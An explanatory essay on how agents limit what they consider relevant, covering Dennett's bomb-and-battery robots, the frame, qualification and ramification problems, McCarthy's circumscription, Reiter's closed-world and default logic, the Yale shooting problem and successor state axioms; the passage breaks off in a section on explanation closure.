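# How an agent's boundary of relevance can be exploited or cause side effects

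## Why an agent must leave things out, and what can go wrong

An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some result, such as a person, a company, a robot or a computer program. To choose well, it has to predict what its actions will lead to, but no agent can predict everything. Someone planning to boil an egg considers the water and the stove and leaves out the neighbour's car, the tides and nearly everything else. Usually this does no harm, but sometimes an omitted thing matters, and the plan fails or achieves its goal while damaging something else. Another agent that knows what has been left out can also exploit the omission. Logicians, philosophers, economists and machine-learning researchers have all worked on parts of this subject, mostly under different names.

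### Three robots and a bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett introduces the difficulty with a story about a robot named R1. R1 learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the room and the key, works out that pulling out the wagon under the battery will bring the battery out, and does so. The bomb is on the same wagon, so it comes out too. R1 already had the bomb's position in its memory, but it never inferred that pulling the wagon would move the bomb.

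R1's designers then build R1D1, which deduces an action's side effects as well as its intended effects. Faced with the same task, it proves that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as the robot starts to prove that the wheels will make more turns than the wagon has wheels. The next model, R2D1, has a method for tagging implications as relevant or irrelevant. It is sitting outside the room, adding irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

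A closure is the assumption, stated or implicit, that the objects, facts and effects an agent represents are all that matter to its decision. R1 acted on a closure when it represented one effect of pulling the wagon, the battery's movement, and behaved as if there were no others. A closure sets the agent's boundary of relevance, which separates what the agent takes into account from what it leaves out. The bomb's movement was outside R1's boundary. R1D1 had hardly any boundary. R2D1 had one, but it had to inspect each thing before leaving it out, which took as much time as having no boundary.

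Dennett argues that an agent needs a way to ignore most of what it knows without first looking at it. Adding rules will not give a purely deductive agent this ability. Dennett quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's explanation that each axiom added to a deductive system permits more conclusions and removes none, so axioms about relevance leave all the unwanted conclusions in place and add more conclusions saying that those are irrelevant.

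Better knowledge does not help either. Dennett imagines an R1D1 with perfect estimates of every probability, including 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that the room will contain no live elephants, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon. Only the estimate about the bomb matters, and R1D1 still has to find it among all the others before time runs out.

### What stays the same, what gets in the way, what else changes

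People who write rules of action in logic met the same difficulty in a more tractable form, as three separate problems. The computer scientist Marianne Winslett (1988) puts each as a question. Which facts remain true after an action? (The frame problem.) Which facts must change? (The ramification problem.) When is it reasonable to assume that the action will succeed? (The qualification problem.)

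John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with one rule that painting an object changes its colour and another that moving an object changes its position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden. We would expect it to still be blue, but the two rules imply only that it is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour. Frame axioms, which state what an action leaves unchanged, can fill this gap, but M kinds of action and N properties require almost M × N of them. A hundred actions and a thousand properties would need close to 100,000 axioms, nearly all of them trivial.

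People evidently manage without such a list. McCarthy (1987), in *The Frame Problem Today*, remarks that nobody recites large numbers of these facts when explaining what an action does. The obvious remedy is to presume that everything stays the same unless there is evidence to the contrary. That presumption proved harder to state exactly than it looks, but logicians now have several ways to do it. One is to use successor state axioms, which list, for each changeable fact, everything that can alter it.

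The qualification problem concerns the many obstacles that can prevent an action from working. Crossing a river in a rowboat, for example, requires unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. McCarthy points out in *Circumscription* that one can keep adding such conditions until the rule for using a boat is almost impossible to apply, and anyone will still be able to think of another. Driving a car likewise requires petrol in the tank, a connected battery, intact wiring and, in an example of McCarthy's that became standard, no potato in the tailpipe. Ginsberg and Smith, in *Reasoning About Action II*, divide the problem into three parts. There may be too many conditions to write down or too many to check each time, and the agent's language may be unable to express some of them. They set the third part aside, but it is probably the worst for an agent acting on its own, because the agent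 cannot check for an obstacle it cannot describe.

McCarthy's answer, a closure in its simplest form, was to assume that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the known facts. He formalized this conjecture as circumscription. If nothing known implies that the oars are missing, the reasoner concludes that the boat can be used. McCarthy acknowledged that this conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. In an earlier paper, *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1977) suggests that this habit of jumping to conclusions explains some of the successes and some of the errors of human reasoning.

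R1 failed because of the ramification problem. Actions have indirect effects, and it is unreasonable to list them all in an action's description. Thielscher's *Computing Ramifications by Postprocessing* gives the example of a light switch. Toggling it changes the switch's position, and the bulb lights up because of a general law that connects the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* gives a more ordinary example, in which a person walks into a room and the person's shirt enters too. The easy remedy for the frame problem is to assume that nothing changes except what the action's description mentions, but this misses indirect effects. Dennett observes that, under this assumption, carrying a plate to the table leaves the turkey behind in the kitchen.

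Obstacles and indirect effects are also hard to tell apart. In Ginsberg and Smith's potato example, an engine cannot run with a blocked exhaust, but that law doesn't determine whether the car will fail to start or the exhaust will blow the potato out when the driver turns the key. Likewise, a block in the path of a robot arm may stop the arm, or the arm may squash the block or knock it aside. The rule that two things cannot occupy one place holds in every case, and the outcome depends on the strength of the arm. If the planner's goal mentions only the arm's destination, the goal gives it no reason to avoid squashing or moving the block, as long as the arm arrives.

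### The philosophers' version

Philosophers borrowed the name "frame problem" for a much larger problem. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) describes it as the difficulty of explaining how a system without magical powers can be sensitive to what is relevant when relevance varies with context.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the frame problem illustrates the difficulty with a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. The robot must revise its belief about where the cup is, but not its beliefs about the teapot or the room temperature. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the robot must also revise its belief about where the spoon is. The robot needs a way to tell which beliefs to reconsider without going through every one. Most programs in the logical tradition use some variant of what the AI researcher Drew McDermott called the sleeping dog strategy, in which the program updates the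 parts of its model that the action is known to affect and leaves the rest unchanged. This takes less computation than checking every belief, but the robot will lose track of the spoon if its model doesn't include the spoon among the things that moving the cup affects.

Jerry Fodor argued that no one can fix the limits of such a search in advance, because anything an agent knows might bear on the consequences of an action, just as any observation might bear on a scientific theory. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Hubert Dreyfus raised a different objection. Taking the cup out matters to a robot making tea because it can now fill the cup, but to one cleaning the cupboard because the shelf underneath is now bare. So the robot must know its context before it can tell what is relevant. But it can recognise the context only by features it has already picked out as relevant,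 and picking those out requires a wider context, which it must recognise in the same way, and so on without end.

There are decent replies to both. A search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, so having access to everything need not be slow. This only partly answers the problem, since a person had to supply the two words, and the puzzle is how a system would work out for itself that bananas and mandolins bear on its task. McDermott replied that people also fail to see what is relevant. A novice at chess has all the information needed to see what a move will lead to, and misses it anyway. An agent with limited time may therefore stop early and accept some errors. Fodor answered that human weakness may excuse having a boundary but does not settle where it should be. He seems right, and where the boundary is placed is what matters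 for an agent's safety.

Researchers also disagree about whether the two problems should share a name. McCarthy (1985), in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, proposed keeping "frame problem" for the narrow question and finding another name for the wide one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on logic-based AI criticises the broad reading more strongly, saying that it makes the problem indistinguishable from that of formalising common sense in general and loses contact with the logical problems that AI researchers discovered. It is sensible to divide the problems as McCarthy did, and to call the wider one the "relevance problem", because logicians have more or less solved the frame problem but have no comparable solution to the relevance problem.

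The narrow solutions also depend on an answer to the wide question. Every formal description of a domain uses fluents, which are facts whose truth can change from one situation to the next, such as the location of a cup. In Fodor's example, a particle is a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is switched on, so flipping one switch changes a fact about every particle in the universe. The logic can handle this, but the example shows that "most things stay the same" holds only for a suitable choice of fluents. The designer picks a small set that seems important, much as a statistician picks variables, and the entry on logic-based AI reports no systematic account of how to do it. The designer has therefore drawn a boundary of relevance by judgement before applying any of the logic.

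### Reasoning from what is missing

Ordinary deductive logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion, because the old proof still stands. Planning is nonmonotonic, since a new fact can remove an earlier conclusion. For example, someone who has concluded that a rowboat will get them across the river drops that conclusion on hearing that the boat has no oars, even though none of the facts they started from has turned out false. Any agent that relies on a closure reasons this way, or should.

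Databases raise the same issue on a smaller scale. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) gives the example of an airline database with no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse. A user who concludes that the flight does not connect those cities is making the closed-world assumption that whatever is neither stated nor derivable is false. Under the open-world assumption, it is unknown. The choice of assumption can change the answer to a query. In another of Reiter's examples, a table shows that teacher a teaches students A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C, with no students listed for teacher d. If a user asks who does not teach B, the closed-world answer is c and d. Under the open-world assumption, no teacher can be named from the table, because it contains no negative facts.

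Closing the world, or treating every unlisted fact as false, is convenient because negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones and don't have to be stored. Reiter notes that this assumes complete knowledge of the domain. An airline can reasonably assume that about its own timetable, but a traveller who does so with a half-remembered list of flights will conclude that any flight missing from the list doesn't exist.

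An agent's world model is the part that predicts the results of its actions, whether a programmer wrote it or the agent learned it from data. Even a model for pouring a beer has to include the fact that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle.

Omitting a possibility from a world model (unawareness) differs from giving it a low probability (uncertainty). McCarthy illustrates this with a puzzle about six people who must cross a river in a small boat. People trying to solve it usually don't consider a bridge upstream or a sea monster at all, so they never assign either a probability. A rower who puts the chance of a leak at one in a hundred can bring a bucket, but one who has never thought of leaks has no estimate to revise and no reason to inspect the hull.

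### Two kinds of misplaced boundary, and two ways to suffer from them

A boundary is too narrow when it leaves out something that would have changed the decision, as R1's did, and too wide when it lets in information that should not have influenced the decision. R1D1's wide boundary slowed it down, but irrelevant information can also lead an agent to a quick but wrong decision.

Either error can happen by accident or be caused deliberately. The bomb might be on the wagon by chance, or a saboteur might have put it there knowing that R1 tracks only the battery. R1's model and its mistake are the same in both cases. A saboteur who knows R1D1 could instead fill the room with objects for it to reason about. The possibility of sabotage matters when judging how safe an omission is. A designer may accept an omission that would cause trouble once in ten thousand ordinary runs, but those odds offer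 no protection against someone who has found it and can arrange the circumstances in which it matters.

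## How logic closes the list of objects and obstacles

McCarthy introduced circumscription with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river in a rowboat that holds two people. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat the missionaries. Circumscription applies to any property, such as being an obstacle. The reasoner conjectures that nothing has the property unless the known facts imply that it does.

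The AI researcher Saul Amarel had reduced the puzzle to three digits, which count the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so it begins at 331 and ends at 000. Most readers easily arrive at a similar representation. McCarthy wanted to know what justifies it, because it doesn't follow from the puzzle's wording, even when combined with common-sense facts about boats and rowing.

McCarthy imagines a listener who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. When the puzzler objects that nobody mentioned a bridge, the listener replies that nobody ruled one out either. The puzzler rules out bridges, so the listener proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse, then having two people row while the others hang on to the outside of the boat. The puzzler gives up and explains the intended solution, but the listener objects that the boat might leak or have no oars,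 or that a sea monster might swallow it.

The listener is right in ordinary logic. A bridge and a leaky boat are both consistent with the puzzle, so it doesn't follow that there is no bridge or that the boat works. The puzzler could add a sentence ruling out every other way across and every mishap, but McCarthy regards this as cheating, since people solve the puzzle without it.

In *Circumscription and Implicit Definability*, Doyle (1985) contrasts ignoring the bridge and the leak with the more familiar practice of ignoring impossible options. Many AI search techniques do the latter to save time, and nobody objects. But the bridge and the leak are possible, so ignoring them requires a choice about which possibilities are good to ignore, and ordinary logic doesn't supply that choice.

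### The circumscription schema

Let P be a property, such as being a block, and let A(P) be everything known, written as one sentence that mentions P. Let Φ be any candidate to stand in for P, so that A(Φ) is the same sentence with Φ in place of P. Circumscribing P means adopting every sentence of this form:

[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

The first condition, A(Φ), requires that the candidate fit everything known about P. The second, ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)), requires that everything satisfying the candidate also have P. If both hold, the right-hand side follows, so everything with P also satisfies the candidate and the two coincide. The formula is a schema, or template, with one instance for each choice of Φ, so using it means finding a candidate that works.

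Suppose the known facts are that *a*, *b* and *c* are blocks, and let Φ(x) be "x is *a*, *b* or *c*". The first condition is trivially true, because *a*, *b* and *c* are each one of *a*, *b* and *c*. The second holds because all three are blocks. It follows that *a*, *b* and *c* are the only blocks. If the fact that *d* is a block is added, the first condition also requires *d* to be one of *a*, *b* and *c*, which nothing known supports. Φ then no longer qualifies, and the conclusion no longer follows.

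The same schema can give a conclusion that is more than a guess. If the facts are that 0 is a natural number and that adding one to a natural number gives another, circumscription yields mathematical induction. The closure is correct here because mathematicians intend those two facts as a complete account of how natural numbers arise.

Disjunctions give a stranger result. Suppose the only known fact is that *a* is a block or *b* is a block. The candidate "x is *a*" fits this fact, and the schema gives "if *a* is a block, it is the only one". The candidate "x is *b*" gives the same for *b*. So circumscription implies that either *a* or *b* is the only block, even though the original fact allowed both to be blocks.

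This matters more for faults than for blocks. Suppose a mechanic knows that a boat has a leaking hull or a cracked oar. If the mechanic minimises faults in this way, they will conclude that the boat has exactly one of the two, so after finding the leak they will have no reason to inspect the oars.

McCarthy credits Ashok Chandra and Patrick Hayes with suggesting the second condition in the schema. Without it, one candidate would prove that only *a* can be a block, and the other that only *b* can. Together, these conclusions contradict the fact that at least one of them is a block. Doyle notes that circumscription leaves two smallest sets of blocks here, though one might expect it to pick out just one. Strengthening the schema to require a unique answer makes it inconsistent on facts like these.

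### Minimal models

Another version of the same idea doesn't depend on finding candidates. A model of some facts is a complete way things could be in which all the facts hold. One model is smaller than another if they contain the same objects and differ only in that some objects with P in the second lack it in the first. A model is minimal if no model is smaller.

McCarthy proves that anything circumscription yields is true in every minimal model. The facts about *a*, *b* and *c* also have models with more than three blocks, but in the minimal ones only *a*, *b* and *c* are blocks. The disjunction "*a* is a block or *b* is a block" has some minimal models in which only *a* is a block and others in which only *b* is. A model in which both are blocks is not minimal, because removing either block leaves a smaller model that still fits the facts. Some sets of facts have no minimal model, because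 each of their models has a smaller one.

### Turning obstacles into objects

If the reasoner assumes that unmentioned objects don't exist, it rules out a bridge, but it also rules out oars for the boat. McCarthy avoids this by stating the common-sense rule as "a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it". The reasoner then assumes that as few things as possible prevent crossing, so it can conclude that the boat is usable without being told about oars.

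The drawback is that the language must treat a leak or a lack of oars as an object. McCarthy defends this by arguing that people already talk about "something wrong with the boat", and he challenges critics to express "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" without such objects. Such objects are also useful in practice, because an agent that cannot describe a particular obstacle can at least represent the possibility that there is one.

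In McCarthy's example, a program has to move block *a* onto block *c*. Its facts list three things that prevent a move: one of the two objects isn't a block, one of them has something on top of it, or the block to be moved is too heavy. Circumscribing "prevents" lets the program conclude that nothing else can prevent the move, but it still has to show that none of the three applies. Its facts state that both objects are blocks. The only stacking they list is *a* on *b*, so circumscribing "on" lets the program conclude that nothing is on top of *a* or *c*. A third circumscription might settle whether *a* is too heavy, by assuming that the facts would show it if it were.

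So a one-step plan can rest on three closures. If someone has put a block on *c* without recording it, the move fails, even though the program has a rule about covered blocks. Irrelevant facts are less of a problem than missing ones, because facts that don't mention the circumscribed predicate don't invalidate the reasoning. They can still waste time, as they did for R1D1.

The results also depend on which predicates the designer uses. One can describe the same arrangement of blocks by what is on what, by what is above what, or by heights and horizontal positions, and circumscription gives different conclusions in each case. McCarthy compares this to choosing a coordinate system, but the choice matters more for an agent that acts, because it determines whether missing information permits an action or blocks it. Minimising "prevents" makes the boat usable unless something is known to be wrong,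 while minimising "seaworthy" would make it unseaworthy given the same lack of information.

Sometimes neither direction is quite right. In another of McCarthy's examples, a passenger has to cross railway tracks to reach a station. A train may be coming, so the passenger should take the bridge. But the passenger shouldn't conclude that a train *is* coming, because it might be the one they want to catch, and they would give up, thinking they were too late. McCarthy suggests minimising "safe to cross", but concedes that this might not be completely satisfactory.

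### The closed-world assumption

Under Reiter's closed-world assumption, the reasoner adds the negation of every individual statement about named things that the database doesn't imply. Mott's *Default non-monotonic logic* gives the example of a school timetable with three entries: Peter teaches maths in term 3, Paul teaches English in term 3, and Mary teaches English in term 1. The seven names can fill the three positions (teacher, subject and term) in 343 ways, so the assumption adds 340 negations, including the statement that maths doesn't teach maths.

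These negations cover only named objects. The timetable implies that Peter, Paul and Mary don't teach maths in term 1, but not that nobody does, because a teacher who isn't in the timetable might. Ruling that out requires a further assumption, domain closure, that every object has a name in the database. Circumscription avoids this gap because it can establish directly that no blocks are on *a*, whereas a default that each particular block is not on *a* needs a second default that *a* is clear.

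The closed-world assumption can also produce a contradiction when a database contains a disjunction. Reiter describes a database of four people, each of whom is in one of two cities. It records where two of them are. For the third, it implies neither that she is in the first city nor that she is in the second, so the reasoner assumes she is in neither, which contradicts the fact that she is in one of them. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent Horn database, which can include statements such as "Foobar supplies all widgets" but none that allow a choice between positive conclusions, such as "everyone is in one city or the other."

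Reiter points out in *On Reasoning by Default* that a database that can answer queries without stored negative facts still needs them to check updates. Suppose it records that one block supports another, and someone enters that the second also supports the first. Only a negative rule, that two blocks cannot support each other, reveals the mistake. A designer who discards such rules to save space therefore makes false entries harder to catch.

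### Default rules and competing sets of beliefs

Reiter's default rules allow more selective assumptions. A default rule has a prerequisite, a consistency condition and a conclusion. For example, if an agent believes something is a bird, and its beliefs don't rule out that the bird can fly, it concludes that the bird can fly. In *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, Reiter (1979) treats such conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn.

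To check the consistency condition, a system has to consider what it can deduce, not just whether an entry is missing. One of Reiter's examples is a travel system that assumes a customer's home town is Palo Alto unless it can deduce otherwise. The field for John Doe's home town may be empty, but if the system has a rule that people live where their employers are and a record that Doe's employer is in another city, it can deduce that he lives there and should not use the default.

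A statement about most members of a group doesn't always support a default assumption about one member. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, contrast "most birds fly" with "most voters prefer Carter". People who hear that Polly is a bird are willing to assume that Polly flies, because the first statement describes a typical bird. They wouldn't assume that Maureen, a voter, prefers Carter, because the second statement only reports a majority.

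Mott observes that defaults look circular. Whether a default applies depends on what else the agent believes, and that depends on which defaults have applied. Reiter's solution, which *Reiter’s logic for default reasoning* states formally, is to start by guessing the complete set of beliefs. The reasoner then draws all the logical consequences of the known facts and applies every default whose prerequisite it has derived and whose consistency condition the guess doesn't contradict. If this produces exactly the guessed set, that set is an extension, meaning an acceptable set of beliefs.

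The same facts and defaults can have several extensions. Suppose university students are typically adults, adults typically have jobs, and university students typically don't. A given student then has a job in one extension and no job in another. Reiter and Criscuolo say that only the second is reasonable, because the rule about students is meant to override the one about adults, but both are acceptable in default logic. They fix this by rewriting the rule about adults so that it applies only when it is consistent to assume that the person isn't a student.

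Quakers are typically pacifists, and Republicans typically are not. For someone who is both, one view is that the right response is to conclude nothing about pacifism, which requires changing both rules. When logicians applied defaults to actions over time, unwanted extensions caused more serious trouble, known as the Yale shooting problem.

Defaults can also mislead without producing a conflict. High-school dropouts are typically adults, and adults typically have jobs. Chained together, the two rules imply that a particular dropout has a job, which Reiter and Criscuolo consider unwarranted. This is arguably worse than the student case, because there is no second extension to show that something is wrong. The repairs work, but the designer has to notice each bad interaction first, and a repaired set of rules may have no extension.

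The three methods give different results when a reasoner knows only that the boat has a leaking hull, a cracked oar, or both. The closed-world assumption rules out both faults, which contradicts what the reasoner knows. Circumscription implies that exactly one fault is present, but not which one. Default rules that presume each part sound give two extensions, one with only the leak and one with only the crack. An agent that adopts either extension will be confident about which part is sound without having inspected anything.

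### Closing the world by looking

All these methods treat a lack of information as evidence, whether or not anyone has checked. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a planner called XII, with which an agent must justify doing this separately for each topic. XII controlled a "softbot", a program that carries out tasks by issuing commands to the Unix operating system.

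The softbot starts from the open-world assumption. When it runs "ls -a" in the directory /tex, it receives a list of all the files there, perhaps paper.tex and proofs.tex. It stores those two facts in one database and records in a second that the list is complete. This is a local closed-world assumption, though Golden and colleagues prefer to call it local closed-world *information*, because the agent gained it from an action that returns exhaustive results.

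If the softbot later needs to know whether some other file is in /tex, it checks the first database and finds nothing. It then checks the second, finds a record that its list of files in /tex is complete, and answers "false". For a directory it hasn't listed, it would answer "unknown". The single record that the list is complete replaces an infinite number of negative facts, one for every file name that isn't in /tex.

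Actions can also destroy completeness. If the softbot knows the length of every file in a directory and then compresses one, its knowledge is no longer complete. Moving a file of unknown length into the directory has the same effect, but moving a file out does no harm. The planner tracks these changes and protects the completeness that a later step relies on. This lets it carry out goals about all the files in a directory, which would otherwise be impossible to confirm.

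Tracking where its information was complete also saved the softbot much work, because it could stop looking. On a set of 22 file-handling problems, 13 of them solvable, it executed 55 steps with this mechanism and 724 without it. Without the mechanism, the softbot failed to finish eight of the problems within the 100-second limit on processor time, and a typical file search included 16 unnecessary directory listings. The difference was smaller on a second set of 14 solvable problems, where it executed 55 steps with the mechanism and 140 without it.

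The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that the action returns everything. Without "-a", "ls" leaves out files whose names begin with a dot, so a designer who declared its output complete would lead the agent to conclude that those files don't exist. The second is that nothing changes without the agent's knowledge. Golden and colleagues assume that the world changes more slowly than the planner plans and acts. If another user adds a file just after the listing, the softbot will still conclude that the file doesn't exist. The actual softbot reduces this risk by putting expiry dates on its beliefs.

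Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas later developed a more general inference method in *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*. It is sound and complete, meaning that it draws every conclusion that follows and no others. The method improves reasoning from a closure, but the closure's truth still depends on the source and time of the observation.

### Puzzles, riverbanks and probabilities

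McCarthy draws a similar distinction between puzzles and life. By convention, a puzzle contains no objects beyond those it mentions or implies, so in a puzzle circumscription acts as a rule of inference. In life it is a rule of conjecture, because nobody has guaranteed that the list of objects is complete, as the person who sets a puzzle does. Someone sitting on a real riverbank when six people walk up with the same problem should therefore treat the result of circumscription as a hypothesis.

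Logicians have become good at revising the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. In *Elaboration Tolerance through Object-Orientation*, Gustafsson and Kvarnström (2003) use a form of circumscription to model the puzzle and 19 variations that McCarthy proposed to test how easily a description can absorb new details. But their system requires the modeller to declare a finite set of objects in advance, so it can include a bridge only after someone has thought to add one.

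McCarthy objects to treating a bridge as merely improbable for two reasons. The first is that it makes little sense to assign a probability to the whole situation, cannibals included, so the probability of a bridge given that situation is hard to take seriously. The second, which he considers more important, is that a reasoner usually doesn't include the bridge or the sea monster in the sample space, the set of possibilities among which it divides probability.

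A Bayesian, who represents beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives, can reply that the need to withdraw conclusions is no argument against probability. Mott points out that probabilistic inference is already nonmonotonic, since new evidence can make a probable conclusion improbable. Probability can also work alongside defaults. Kyburg, in *Evidential and Practical Certainty*, argues for a two-level system in which an agent adopts default assumptions because they are highly probable and can abandon them in special circumstances.

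A sample space can also include events that nobody listed in advance. Saparov and Mitchell (2021) built a Bayesian program that infers additions to its model of the world as it reads. A Bayesian can also include a catch-all, "something else goes wrong", without listing specific causes such as a leak or a monster. McCarthy's "something wrong with the boat" could serve as one. A rower whose boats have failed for unforeseen reasons on one trip in fifty could give it a probability of 2 per cent, and stay off the river if failure would be fatal. Circumscription cannot support that decision, because it yields only the conclusion that the boat works, without a probability that it will fail.

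This reply refutes the claim that probabilities don't help, but McCarthy is still right about where the possibilities come from. A catch-all gives the rower a reason for caution but no reason to inspect the hull rather than the oars. A sample space without a catch-all closes the list of possibilities more strictly than circumscription ever does. If an agent divides all its probability among outcomes with no bridge, the bridge has a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it because Bayes' rule revises a probability by multiplying it. When someone points out a bridge upstream, a reasoner using circumscription drops the conclusion that there isn't one, but the Bayesian agent has to construct a new sample space, and Bayes' rule doesn't specify how.

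## How logic closes the list of effects

A planner has to predict what its actions will change and what they will leave unchanged, and the second list is much longer. Logicians often write both in the situation calculus, McCarthy's notation for a world in which all change comes from named actions. S₀ is the initial situation, do(a,s) is the situation after doing action a in situation s, and F(s) means that the fluent F is true in s. An effect axiom states what an action changes. For example, if block *b* is on block *c*, moving *b* to the table leaves nothing on *c*.

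### Counting what stays the same

Suppose a domain has 10 actions and 20 fluents, and each action changes two fluents. Describing the changes takes 10 × 2 = 20 effect axioms. Each action also leaves 18 fluents unchanged, which takes another 10 × 18 = 180 frame axioms. An eleventh action of the same kind would need 18 more frame axioms, and a new fluent that none of the ten actions affects would need 10. A designer who writes separate axioms for true fluents staying true and false fluents staying false needs even more. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, counts this way and gets a worst case of about 2 × 10 × 20 = 400 for a domain of this size.

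McCarthy and Hayes ran into the problem with a plan to look up someone's phone number and dial it. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (Schubert, 1990) recounts that they could not prove the plan would work, because their axioms did not rule out that looking up the number would make the telephone disappear. They had to add axioms stating that the caller still has the telephone and that the other person stays where they are. The second is doubtful, since the other person might leave home while the caller is looking up the number. A planner needs such frame axioms to prove that a good plan works, but a false one can lead it to accept a bad plan.

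### The gun that unloads itself

McCarthy hoped to replace all the frame axioms with one rule and a circumscription. The rule is that a fact persists through an action unless something about the action is abnormal with respect to that fact:

Holds(f,s) ∧ ¬Ab(f,a,s) → Holds(f,do(a,s))

Here Ab(f,a,s) means that something about doing a in s stops f from being true. Circumscribing Ab makes abnormalities as few as the known facts allow, so nothing should change without a known cause.

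Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this on a very short story, now known as the Yale shooting problem after their university. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then fires it at a person who was alive at the start. There are four axioms. The person is alive in S₀. Loading makes the gun loaded. Shooting with a loaded gun kills the person, and is abnormal with respect to the person being alive. The fourth axiom is the persistence rule. No axiom mentions waiting, so we would expect the gun to stay loaded and the person to die. But the axioms have two minimal models:

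| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | loaded, alive | loaded, alive | dead | Shooting ends the person's life |
| Unintended model | loaded, alive | not loaded, alive | alive | Waiting unloads the gun |

Every model of the axioms has at least one abnormality. Either the gun stays loaded during the wait and the shot is abnormal because it kills the person, or the gun doesn't stay loaded and the wait is abnormal. Both models in the table are minimal because each has exactly one abnormality. Circumscription yields only what is true in both, so it implies that the person is alive until the shot, but not whether they survive it.

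Default logic gives two extensions that match the two models. This surprised Hanks and McDermott, because in familiar cases, such as the Quaker who is also a Republican, two rules conflict, whereas here different uses of a single default conflict, the default that nothing is abnormal. A reasoner who works forwards from S₀ assumes that the wait is normal, infers that the gun is still loaded, and has to accept that the shot is abnormal. A reasoner who works backwards from the shot assumes that it is normal, infers that the gun wasn't loaded, and has to accept that the wait unloaded it. Reiter thought that a reasoner should select one extension and reason within it until new information forces a change. An agent that happened to select the second extension would conclude that it could safely fire.

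Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which selects the intended model. Hanks and McDermott accept that this captures a simple notion of persistence, but they point out that if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded. Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription to express Shoham's preference. Hanks and McDermott object that the preference alone then determines the conclusion, and that the logician picked it because it gives the answer they already wanted. Mott is less pessimistic. When the same story is written as a program in the logic language Prolog, the program correctly concludes that the victim dies, although Mott could not say what Prolog does beyond minimising. Mott suggests that common sense may combine several simple mechanisms, none of which is enough alone.

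A contributor to ETAI's *Colloquium Actions and Change* makes a different objection, that the axioms don't really describe waiting. If we heard that a gun was loaded and that something unspecified then happened to it, we would also wonder whether it was still loaded. We are sure that waiting leaves a gun loaded because we know what waiting is, not because of a general presumption of normality. This seems right, and it suggests that the axioms should specify what can unload a gun.

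### Listing every cause

Reiter's solution does this for every fluent. For a fluent F, let γ⁺(a,s) be a formula that collects all the listed ways in which an action a can make F true in situation s, and let γ⁻(a,s) collect all the listed ways in which it can make F false. The effect axioms say that these causes are sufficient:

γ⁺(a,s) → F(do(a,s))

γ⁻(a,s) → ¬F(do(a,s))

Reiter then adds the causal completeness assumption that there are no other causes. If F was false and is now true, γ⁺ must have held, and if F was true and is now false, γ⁻ must have held. As long as no action can make F both true and false at once, all of this fits into a single successor state axiom:

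F(do(a,s)) ↔ γ⁺(a,s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a,s))

F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action didn't make it false. In the shooting story, loading makes the gun loaded and no listed action unloads it, so the two axioms are:

Loaded(do(a,s)) ↔ a = load ∨ Loaded(s)

Alive(do(a,s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s))

Waiting now leaves the gun loaded, the shot kills the person, and there is no model in which the gun unloads itself.

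The domain with 10 actions and 20 fluents needs 20 successor state axioms, one per fluent, in place of 20 effect axioms and 180 frame axioms. Reiter also uses one precondition axiom per action, which brings the total to 30, plus some routine axioms stating that different action names stand for different actions. The precondition axioms also close a list, in this case the list of conditions an action requires. Necessary conditions are easy to state, such as that a robot can move a block *only if* nothing is on top of it, but a planner also needs sufficient conditions to know when the move will be possible. Soutchanski describes Reiter's approach as ignoring the minor qualifications and changing "only if" to "if and only if", which leaves out unlikely obstacles such as a potato in a car's tailpipe.

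The method also assumes that actions have definite results, take no time and happen one after another, and that the designer has written every indirect effect into the effect axioms. Soutchanski therefore says it solves the frame problem "sometimes".

Causal completeness is the assumption most likely to cause trouble. One of Soutchanski's examples is an axiom under which painting is the only action that changes an object's colour. But moving an object into a pot of paint also changes its colour, an exception mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a designer might easily forget. With Soutchanski's axiom, a robot that drops a red block into blue paint can prove that the block is still red. Observing that the block is blue doesn't remove this conclusion, because successor state axioms belong to ordinary monotonic logic. The robot is left with a contradiction until someone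 rewrites the axiom, whereas under circumscription the conclusion would have been a conjecture that the robot would withdraw.

### Leaving some effects open

Schubert, building on work by Andrew Haas, uses explanation closure, a more flexible version of the same idea. The designer lists the actions that could account for each kind of change, without having to say exactly when they produce it.

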